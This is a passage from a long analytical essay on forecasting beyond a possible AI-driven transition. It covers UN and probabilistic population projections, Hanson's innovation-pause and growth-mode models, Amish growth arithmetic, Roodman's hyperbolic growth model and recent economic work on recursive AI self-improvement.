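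The blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to fears of a shrinking population in 2022. Most of the arguments in his *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* are unrelated to a singularity. He argues that world population will keep rising for the rest of the century, that most of the countries due to shrink will do so slowly, and that it is odd to worry about a shortage of workers and mass unemployment from automation at the same time. He then gives what he calls his real argument, that "2100 is not a real year". He expects that AI, or failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence, will transform the world beyond useful speculation before then. He puts the chance that neither will at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

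Alexander's figure differs slightly from the chance of avoiding the transition, because genetically engineered humans would still be humans with genes and a culture. He also argues, more modestly, that even without a singularity, technology will probably change enough by 2100 to make underpopulation not worth worrying about. This claim resembles Sumner's robot scenario and is easier to defend. In an appendix, Alexander sets his objection aside and, partly as a joke, makes the kind of forecast he has just dismissed, extending current trends until the Amish outnumber the general American population in about 2250.

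### What stays predictable

Popper's argument does not rule out predicting that someone will make a discovery, even if nobody can predict its content. For example, nobody can show that a particular number is a prime larger than any now known without making the discovery. But mathematicians will very likely know a larger prime by 2100, because Euclid proved that there is no largest one and people keep looking.

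Masrani accepts long-range predictions that rest on physical laws, such as the return of Halley's Comet in 2061. He argues that laws hold everywhere and always, whereas trends stop, and he thinks forecasts of superintelligence rest only on trends. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that climate scientists also make forecasts many decades ahead. Masrani replies that they use physical laws. This only partly answers the objection, because the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which in turn depends on technology that nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists handle this by making their forecasts conditional on emissions, and other forecasters can do the same. Physical laws would also still hold after the transition, so if nothing can travel faster than light, digital replicators won't either.

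The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that predictability is a matter of degree and differs from one aspect of the future to another. It also doesn't have to fall steadily as forecasts look further ahead. It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom considers the future predictable to some degree if a forecaster can rule out a single scenario or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another. By that low standard, people can certainly predict something about the world after the transition.

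The traveller analogy helps a forecaster only if the traveller's destination is known. The closest thing to a destination in Bostrom's paper is his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true, funding one field rather than another would change when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false, for example if some technology is physically possible but too difficult ever to develop.

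If it is true, a forecaster can learn about distant capabilities by calculating which machines known physics permits, without foreseeing how anyone will build them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something like this for space travel in 1903, more than half a century before Sputnik. This method avoids Popper's objection because the calculation uses only present knowledge.

Bostrom concedes, however, that a civilisation may never use a capability it has. Long-run forecasts are usually about family size, religion and forms of government, which depend mostly on what people choose to do with their capabilities. Sumner could therefore be right that nobody can predict fertility after the transition, even if Bostrom is right about predictability.

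### How much weight a no-transition forecast keeps

A forecaster who fully accepts the argument for stopping at the transition can still forecast what will happen if there is no transition. The weight of that forecast is the probability that no transition has occurred by the forecast date. If the chance of a transition is h each year, the probability of none after t years is (1 − h)^t. Counting from 2026, t is 74 for the year 2100 and 274 for 2300.

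| Yearly chance of transition | None by 2050 | None by 2100 | None by 2200 | None by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 69% | 42% | 25% |
| 1% | 79% | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| 2% | 62% | 22% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 48% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Alexander's 5 to 10 per cent chance of no transition by 2100 corresponds to a constant yearly chance of transition of between 3 and 4 per cent, counting from 2022. At that rate, he is right to ignore forecasts for 2300 that assume no transition.

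The forecaster in the earlier example gives an 80 per cent chance that, without a transition, fewer than four billion people will be alive in 2300. Suppose she has no idea what would happen after a transition. If the yearly chance of a transition is 0.5 per cent, her overall probability lies somewhere between 20 and 95 per cent, which is vague but rules out a little. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, the range is 0.3 to 99.9 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

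The case for forecasting is much stronger for nearer dates. In *Against "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries"*, the actuary Mary Pat Campbell objected to Alexander's post on these grounds, pointing out that the American Social Security trust fund would run out in about a decade and that many public pension plans already depend on a growing number of taxpayers. Even if the chance of a transition is 2 per cent a year, the chance of none by 2043 is about 71 per cent. Although Sumner has doubts about prediction, he would not base fiscal policy on the expectation of winning the lottery with AI.

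Nobody knows the yearly chance of a transition, and uncertainty about it raises the probability of no transition. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent are equally likely to be the true rate. She should average the table's two probabilities of no transition by 2300, 0.4 and 25 per cent, which gives about 13 per cent. If she instead averaged the rates to get 1.25 per cent, she would put the probability at only about 3 per cent. Almost all of the 13 per cent comes from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. If no transition has happened by 2100, she should then think the lower rate about three times as likely as the higher.

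She may also think the transition might never happen. If she gives that a one in ten chance, the weight of a no-transition forecast cannot fall below 10 per cent, however far ahead she looks. In his debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge said the second most likely outcome was that people fail to manage the complexity of software and no Singularity occurs.

The yearly chance of a transition could rise as software improves, in which case the table overstates the chance of reaching distant dates without one. But the case for stopping at the transition depends heavily on the yearly chance. Someone confident that it is 2 per cent or more can reasonably ignore a forecast for 2300 that assumes no transition, while someone who puts it at 0.5 per cent would be ignoring a future that has a one in four chance of happening.

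## Projecting population and culture over centuries

A forecaster who gives a world without a transition a one in four chance of lasting until 2300 still has to work out what that world would be like. The usual method is trajectory analysis, which extends current trends, especially in births and deaths. Births and deaths are a sensible starting point because populations change slowly, and everyone who will be over 24 in 2050 has already been born. Extending a trend can also reveal consequences that nobody would notice within a lifetime. The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) compares the exercise to predicting a basketball game from its first five minutes, which nobody can do reliably, although a coach may still call a timeout if the opening looks bad.

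### How the calculation works

Demographers mostly project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women in each age group, usually five years wide. To project five years ahead, they move everyone up one age group, subtract the people who die, add the babies born to women of each age, and adjust for migration. They repeat this for each later five-year period.

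The most important input is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at today's birth rates. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, or 2.05 where few people die young.

Age structure can keep a population growing for decades after fertility has fallen to replacement. A hypothetical country has 4 million children, 3 million parents and 2 million grandparents. If each generation now has just enough children to replace itself, the counts become 4, 4 and 3 million after one generation and 4, 4 and 4 million after two. The population grows from 9 million to 12 million, although the number of children never rises.

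This momentum runs out within about a lifetime, and the projection then depends almost entirely on the fertility rate the demographer chose. At 2.35 children per woman, each generation is about 15 per cent larger than the last. After nine generations, or roughly 250 years, the population is about three and a half times its original size.

### Between two billion and thirty-six billion

In its medium scenario, the UN assumed that fertility in every country would move to 1.85 children per woman and then return to replacement by 2175 at the latest. Life expectancy would keep rising, reaching between 87 and 106 years by 2300, depending on the country. The high and low scenarios differ mainly in their final fertility rate, which is 2.35 in the high scenario and 1.85 in the low one.

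Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) give more recent projections, with probabilities attached, in *Probabilistic population forecasting*. They extended the UN's newer statistical method by adding expert judgement, according to the summary of a talk, *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections*. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* reports their median figures.

| World population (billions) | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
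|---|---|---|---|
| UN, low | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| UN, medium | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| UN, high | 14.0 | 21.2 | 36.4 |
| Raftery and Ševčíková, median | 11.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 |

A difference of half a child per woman therefore changes the projection from 2.3 billion people to 36.4 billion. The UN also ran a projection that held each country's fertility at its late-1990s level. This gave 134 trillion people in 2300, or nearly one for every square metre of land, which the UN called unrealistic. Even someone who wants only to extend present trends has to choose between holding birth rates constant and letting them continue to fall, and the two lead to opposite results.

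The UN wrote that its scenarios "are not forecasts." Population holds steady at nine billion in the medium scenario because the UN assumed that fertility in every country would return to replacement. The evidence for such a return is poor. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, note that about two-thirds of the world's people live in countries with fertility below replacement, and that countries that have fallen below it have almost always stayed there. About a third live in countries with fertility below 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. The UN's lowest long-run fertility assumption, 1.85, now looks rather high.

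Spears and colleagues calculated that if the whole world converged on 1.2 children per woman, the recent rate in East Asia, and stayed there, the population would fall below one billion in 2340 and halve again by 2380. If fertility instead began to recover in 2125, they found, the population would settle at about 8 billion.� recovery beginning in 2175 would leave it at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen.

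Raftery and Ševčíková forecast a likely range of 2 to 26 billion people in 2300, nearly as wide as the gap between the UN's low and high scenarios. They also estimate a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300, a figure that Spears and colleagues cite. Raftery and Ševčíková's median for 2100 may already be too high. An updated version of Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections* (2023) reports that the UN's 2024 projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion in 2100.

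Economists use such distant figures to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They discount this harm, counting a dollar of damage for less the later it occurs. Even so, Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, say that capturing the vast majority of the discounted damage requires projections of population, output and emissions over roughly 300 years. The American government had previously relied on five scenarios that ended in 2100, which critics thought too narrow. Rennert and colleagues instead use projections that state their uncertainty explicitly.

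Output is even harder to project than population. If income per person grows by 1 per cent a year, it will be about 15 times as high in 2300 as in 2026, and if it grows by 2 per cent, about 227 times as high. Nobody can tell from a few decades of data which of these rates will last for almost three centuries.

The cohort-component method counts only people, so it leaves out digital replicators. The UN lists four reasons why a population grows: fertility above replacement, falling mortality, immigration and a favourable age structure. Software could affect any of these, and the experts Raftery and Ševčíková consulted could have allowed for AI by widening their ranges, but the result would still be a number of humans. Projections of output are a little more flexible because software can produce goods, so a wide enough range might include AI-driven growth. Rennert and colleagues allow for changes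 in technology, but an economy run by something other than people would be a much larger change. It is safest to treat all these figures as conditional on there being no transition, even when this is unstated.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Vinge, used to expect a fast-growing world economy to continue. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, called *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he says that he used to mock science fiction set centuries ahead with technology much like our own, and that the joke is now on him. His new default forecast goes like this:

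1. Fertility falls below replacement almost everywhere and stays there.
2. World population shrinks, and the economy shrinks with it.
3. Innovation nearly stops, starting in about 40 years and lasting for several centuries.
4. Population grows again through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews.

The evidence Spears and colleagues collected supports the first step, at least for the coming decades. Hanson adds that many past cultures saw low fertility as a serious problem and that nearly all failed to fix it. He thinks that large enough payments to parents would work, and that governments could borrow the money. But he doubts that today's elites would accept the reduced gender equality, shorter schooling and earlier marriage that might come with more births.

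How fast the population would shrink depends on how low fertility falls. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson assumes 30-year generations and says the population would halve every 30 years at a fertility of 1.05 (half of replacement), every 60 years at 1.48, and every 120 years at 1.68. The first two figures are right, but with replacement at 2.1, a fertility of 1.68 would halve the population about every 93 years. Halving every 120 years would require a fertility of about 1.77. The error makes little difference to his conclusion.

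If each generation lasted 25 years and were half the size of the last, ten billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or 830 years. Nobody expects this to happen, since some group would surely keep having children, but it shows that fertility rates already found in South Korea could not last even a thousand years.

In the third and most original step, Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that most growth comes from innovation, and that a world economy of a given size produces a roughly constant number of innovations a year. The easy ideas run out, but a richer world is better at finding hard ones, and so far the two effects have roughly balanced. If the economy fell to a tenth of its peak, innovation would fall to a tenth of its peak rate or less. A shrinking economy would also lose economies of scale and have an older workforce.

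Hanson uses this to estimate how much innovation is left. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until the peak and afterwards halves every H years forever. Measured in units of the peak year's output, total output after the peak is H/ln 2, a finite amount. An economy that kept growing would produce the same total in T years, where

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is about 43 years. Hanson assumes 30 years of growth before the peak, so the world can expect about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the accustomed pace. If the halving time H is 30 or 120 years instead, the total is 58 or 92 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of 30 years looks pessimistic because the UN projects a peak in the mid-2080s. With 60 years of growth before the peak, the middle estimate rises from 73 to 103 years.

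A reader objected that innovation would slow down rather than stop, which is a fair complaint about the word "halt". If the peak came in the mid-2050s and the economy then halved every 60 years, innovation would run at half its peak rate in the 2110s and at about 6 per cent of it in 2300. People living through the first century of this decline might not call it a pause.

Over a longer period, Hanson is closer to the truth. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the growth of technology depends on the number of people and on the technology they already have. If population falls exponentially, the growth rate of technology does too, and income per person approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology raises incomes by 1 per cent a year when population peaks, and this rate halves every 60 years. Incomes would level off at about 2.4 times their level at the peak.

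The best evidence against Hanson is in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per hundred people had about 27 per cent more growth in output per working-age adult, and almost no difference in total output. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues think firms short of young workers invested in labour-saving technology. Consistent with this, countries with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents and had faster productivity growth.

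This is evidence against the claim that fewer births mean a smaller economy, but it does not refute Hanson. World population grew throughout the period, and a country with few births could use inventions from elsewhere, whereas a world with a shrinking population would have no outside source of inventions. The estimate for total output also has a margin of error of about 25 per cent either way. Acemoglu and colleagues found that military deaths in the Second World War, which made young workers scarce, predicted higher output per worker later, while total deaths predicted lower output. So a shortage of young people seems to encourage automation, but a smaller population may still reduce productivity.

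### How many Amish in 2300?

Hanson's fourth step depends on small groups continuing to grow for centuries. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Groups that already resist innovation would lose little when it stopped, and he expects them to discard many of the values and inventions people now care about.

There were about 280,000 Amish in 2013. If their numbers keep doubling at a steady rate, the total in 2300 is as follows.

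| Doubling time | Amish in 2300 | Year they reach 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.8 billion | 2391 |
| 20 years | 6 billion | 2315 |
| 16 years | 70 billion | 2255 |

None of these doubling times is far-fetched. The Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to the 2013 figure by doubling every 16 years. Isegoria's *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022) quotes estimates of 177,910 in 2000 and 373,620 in 2022, which imply a doubling time of just over 20 years. A reader of Overcoming Bias gives 378,190 for 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 23 years over the most recent decade. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) found no strong trend in the growth rate over time. The counts are rough, and it is unclear whether the later figures mark the start of a real slowdown, but doubling every 16 years instead of every 25 makes the projected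 population in 2300 almost ninety times larger.

Defection matters even more. According to Isegoria, the average Amish family has five or more children, and at least 85 per cent of them join the church as adults. With five children per couple and 85 per cent retention, each generation is a little over twice the size of the last, if one ignores early deaths and people who never marry. With generations of 25 years, the 280,000 Amish of 2013 would become 1.6 billion by 2300. They would number only about 30 million if retention were 60 per cent, and would not grow if it were 40 per cent.

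Retention might also rise. If the people who dislike the plain life leave, and a taste for it passes from parents to children through genes or upbringing, a larger share of each generation will want to stay. Isegoria cites Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending for this theory. The process meets Lewontin's three conditions, though nobody knows how strong the effect is. Leaving also doesn't always reduce fertility much. A reader of Overcoming Bias estimates that about 30 per cent of the ultra-Orthodox leave, but says that in Israel those who do generally become Modern Orthodox and still have large families.

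Land does not constrain Amish growth much yet. UnHerd reports that the Amish founded about half of their 500 or so settlements in this century, and that cheap farmland is plentiful away from America's big cities. But land would run short long before they numbered six billion. If every family of seven had a 20-hectare farm, six billion people would need about 170 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. Most of them would have to live some other way, probably with more neighbours and more contact with the outside world, and it is hard to say whether they would still have large families.

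The norms behind the large families might also change. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is the main cause, fertility could fall quickly once women had other choices, as it has in most of the world. Some of Hanson's readers also doubt that a taboo on innovation would last, because anyone who broke it after everyone else stopped inventing things could make a fortune.

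The general argument is more robust than the forecast about the Amish. People who have many children, and whose children do the same, can reasonably be expected to make up a growing share of a shrinking population, but their religion and use of technology are much harder to predict. Suppose one group doubles every 20 years while everyone else halves every 60. The group's growth advantage is then about 4.6 per cent a year, and a group the size of today's Amish would need only about 215 years to become half of humanity. The advantage would have to last that long, but different groups could hold it at different times. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that the eventual winners might be a fusion of existing cultures or something new.

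### Human-level AI against the pause

Hanson recognises that AI could make all of this irrelevant. If human-level AI became cheap before the economy fell too far, machines could take the place of the missing workers, and innovation would continue. He calls reaching human-level AI by the deadline "quite a challenge" in his post on the remaining innovation, and mentions it only as an off chance in *Turn the Ship*. He warns that policies to slow AI would make the deadline harder to meet.

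Anyone who accepts Hanson's pause in innovation should also give projections of human population more weight than the earlier table of probabilities suggests. The table assumed that the yearly chance of a transition stays constant, but if that chance depends on innovation, it should fall as innovation fades. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year for 30 years and then halves every 60 years. The probability of no transition by 2300 is then about 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent at a constant rate. Starting from 0.5 per cent a year, it is 57 per cent instead of 25, and starting from 2 per cent, it is 11 per cent instead of 0.4.

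Falling birth rates could instead bring the transition closer if, as the findings of Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, a shortage of young workers leads firms to automate, at least while the economy is still large enough to pay for the research. Hanson's calculation leaves out this effect because it treats innovation as a single quantity that rises and falls with output. A smaller research effort might still produce human-level AI sooner if more of it went into replacing labour.

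Hanson now treats low fertility as one symptom of what he calls cultural drift, in which cultures change in ways that make them worse at sustaining themselves, and selection no longer corrects the change. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he is "a bit more optimistic" about solving the problem if human-level AI or ems (software emulations of particular human brains, which can work and be copied) arrive before the present civilisation falls. In the replies, readers discuss the idea that competition between firms could select AI cultures that work well, even if human cultures continue to drift. One reader objects that an AI system that gets copied because it earns money for its owner need not help people to have children or pass on their way of life. The objection seems right, because a market that selects AI systems for profit could produce cultures that last for centuries without preserving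 any human one.

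## Using the history of economic growth to date the next transition

Population projections extend a few decades of data. Economic growth looks fairly steady over a few decades, but over thousands of years it has sped up enormously. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. A forecaster who extends the longer record should expect another speed-up, and may be able to estimate when it will come. Robin Hanson argued this long before he began to predict an innovation pause.

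Growth could speed up without the transition happening, for example if output soared while people remained in charge, and software could also take over a stagnant economy. But Hanson and later writers mostly think computers would cause the speed-up, so an estimated date for it is some evidence about when the transition might happen.

### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe all of human history as a short series of these modes. By May 2000, his revised paper used 54 estimates of world output, from two million BC to AD 2000. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from population figures by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. Hanson replaced De Long's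 oldest figures with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

He then looked for a few exponential curves that would match the series when combined. Simple addition took four curves, and one of them had no obvious meaning. He preferred a formula that economists use to combine inputs, which joins an old economy x and a new economy y as

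(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is large, the total is close to the size of the bigger economy, so growth jumps when the new economy overtakes the old one. If a is close to 0, growth speeds up gradually. With this formula, Hanson needed only three curves, and his average error was 1.7 per cent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
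|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The first row describes the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson included it because an economy like ours had to wait for an animal with hands and a brain as big as a human's. The change from hunting to farming was sudden, with *a* at 2.4, and Hanson points out that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry was very gradual, with *a* at 0.094. Hanson explains that the world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years because he thought industry was still taking over, and halfway through a gradual change the economy grows at only about half its eventual rate.

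Hanson estimated the speed of the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

To estimate the date, he assumed that growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming, counted from 2020 at 6.3 years each, it will end in 2075 or 2067. If it lasts for 16, the number of times brain size doubled, it would end in 2120. He also tried measuring each mode by how far it had raised output above what earlier modes would have produced alone. By that measure, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, or, using the comparison with brains, should arrive in 2072.

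Hanson calculates that if such a mode began to affect growth noticeably in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He acknowledges that this seems fantastic, but replies that similar predictions made before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic. He tentatively suggests that the jumps occur because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. On this view, a new mode starts as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy and doesn't slow down as it comes to dominate.

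### Three speed-ups are a small sample

Hanson has only three speed-ups, one of them estimated from fossil evidence. If they are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about half a week to seven weeks. That is surprisingly narrow for such a small sample, but it assumes that Hanson chose the right formula. Another of his formulas, a sum of four curves, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, and gives possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Its possible dates for the next growth mode are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

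Hanson's forecast has changed as he revised his model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a post to an email list, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. The May 2000 revision gave a doubling time of weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson expected one "measured in days, not years". His later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gave a month or less, starting within a century or so.

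Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

With Hanson's parameters, output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. His preferred model was too slow in an earlier test and too fast in this one, so a date from it could easily be wrong by several decades. If the world economy begins to shrink in the 2050s, as Hanson now fears, industry may never complete the doublings he was counting.

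### Growth that speeds up all the time

A rival model has no separate modes. The economist Michael Kremer developed it in 1993 from two assumptions. First, more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology rises with population. Second, for most of history better technology fed more people without making each of them much richer, so population grew in step with technology. In the simplest version, the growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself. With income per person near subsistence, output Y obeys the same rule:

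dY/dt = aY².

To see what follows, it helps to look at 1/Y, which falls by the same amount, a, every year. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years

1/Y = 1/Y₀ − at.

Output first doubles when 1/Y falls by half, which takes 1/(2aY₀) years. The next doubling removes half of what remains of 1/Y, so it takes 1/(4aY₀) years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Output therefore becomes infinite at t = 1/(aY₀). This curve is a hyperbola, whereas an exponential curve takes the same time for every doubling and never reaches infinity.

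In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The most careful version is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The paper starts from world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, based on four million people each living on $400 a year. Roodman replaced the square in the equation with Y^(1+B), estimated B from the data, and added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can change the course of all later growth. In one of his first twenty simulated histories, growth explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still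 hasn't by AD 5000.

The accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), estimates B at 0.55. Kremer had found 1.22 for population up to 1960. Any value above zero makes output infinite at a finite date, but with 0.55 each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last, instead of half as long. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the explosion only a possibility, but starting from output in 2019, the model gives odds of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that the explosion never happens. The median date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

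Other choices of data and method give medians between 2041 and 2060. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) got 2052, give or take 10 years, from a separate fit. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they used De Long's output figures, which depend on much the same population estimates.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that starts to matter as output rises, such as the limited flow of energy from the sun. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and output soared and then crashed to zero. His main conclusion is that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse. He wants forecasters to weigh this long view against what they know about the present.

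### Guesses about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, examines the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, and objects that the figures for ancient output are largely guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world growth, one by De Long and one by the Maddison Project. Angus Maddison, whose work the project continues, relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population figures for the years before 1500. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

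Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC came from a 1984 paper that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman noticed that the paper's area and density give 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so there would be no growth between those dates for Hanson's hunting mode to describe. The corrected figure is also a guess, so it doesn't refute Hanson, but his doubling time of 224,000 years for that mode is much less certain than its three digits suggest.

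Roodman admits that the data are very bad. To test how much this matters, he raised all his estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, and then lowered them in the same way. The oldest estimates changed by a factor of 2.7, but the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050, so the date doesn't depend on the exact level of ancient output. This is a weaker test of the curve's shape, because he moved all the figures in the same direction. Where he had no estimate of income per person before 1500, he assumed that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore has average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

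He also replies that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim. Garfinkel tests whether growth is proportional to output, which means that B equals 1, but weaker acceleration can still produce an explosion. That is correct, though the broader claim is harder to refute with such poor data.

### The slowdown since about 1970

The data for recent decades are much better, and they fit the hyperbola badly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the past half-century has lagged well behind the long-term trend. On Roodman's curve, ignoring random shocks, the last doubling of output before 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. The next doubling should finish by about 2028, which would require growth of 8 per cent a year. Roodman also found that output in the nineteenth century grew much faster than his model would have predicted from earlier data.

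The best reply to this objection is in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. This loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer increased the population. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that new ideas probably become harder to find, so an economy needs an ever-growing population just to keep growing at a steady rate. This would explain why growth has not accelerated since 1880. Software that could do research would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more copies of the researcher. Davidson thinks growth above 30 per cent a year could follow.

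American economic growth fits this account poorly. Population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, as Roodman points out, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Americans may have made up for slower population growth by borrowing foreign ideas or putting more people into research. Roodman also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, since standard growth models produce it only if the modeller assumes that something else, such as technology, already grows at a steady rate.

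Davidson's reply preserves the mechanism but undermines the date. If the feedback loop broke more than a century ago, the curve that reaches infinity in 2047 describes a process that has stopped. The date of the next speed-up then depends on when software can replace human researchers, which we can't estimate from ancient output figures.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. They find that this pattern fits many countries and periods better than exponential growth does. In the earlier *Additive Growth*, Philippon infers that growth rates will eventually approach zero. But he also finds that the size of the yearly gain changed three times in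 250 years (in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930), so his model can hardly rule out another change.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Since 2025 economists have begun to study the feedback loop in AI research directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, asks whether there could be a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for everything from slight feedback to full autonomy. It also treats self-sustaining acceleration as a separate question from whether AI can do all of AI research. A company could automate every researcher's job and still see progress slow down if each discovery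 made the next one hard enough to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to add 0.5 per cent in the next development cycle, 0.25 per cent in the one after, and so on. The improvements approach a total of 2 per cent. If each improvement is 0.9 times the last, the total approaches 10 per cent. If each is at least as large as the last, the total has no limit. The reproduction number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder, and it can be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

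It can also be below 1 while progress is rapid, so recent progress is hard to interpret. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds this kind of outside input fixed. AI systems could improve quickly for years because companies keep buying chips, then improve more slowly when the companies stop.

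Computing power might also limit the loop, because researchers need it to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this by combining computing power and research labour in the formula that Hanson used to join farming to industry. If a is positive, a laboratory with enough automated researchers can manage without more chips. If a is strongly negative, output depends on whichever input is scarcer, and a million extra researchers would mostly wait for computer time. Whitfill and Wu estimated a from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This is better evidence than guesses about prehistory, but it covers only four laboratories and eleven years.

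In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note for METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, Cunningham and Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say shortages of data, computing power or experiments might stop it early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. The most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They call their numerical estimates "very loose", so although economists can now state the condition for a takeoff fairly precisely, they cannot yet say whether AI research meets it.

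### After the speed-up

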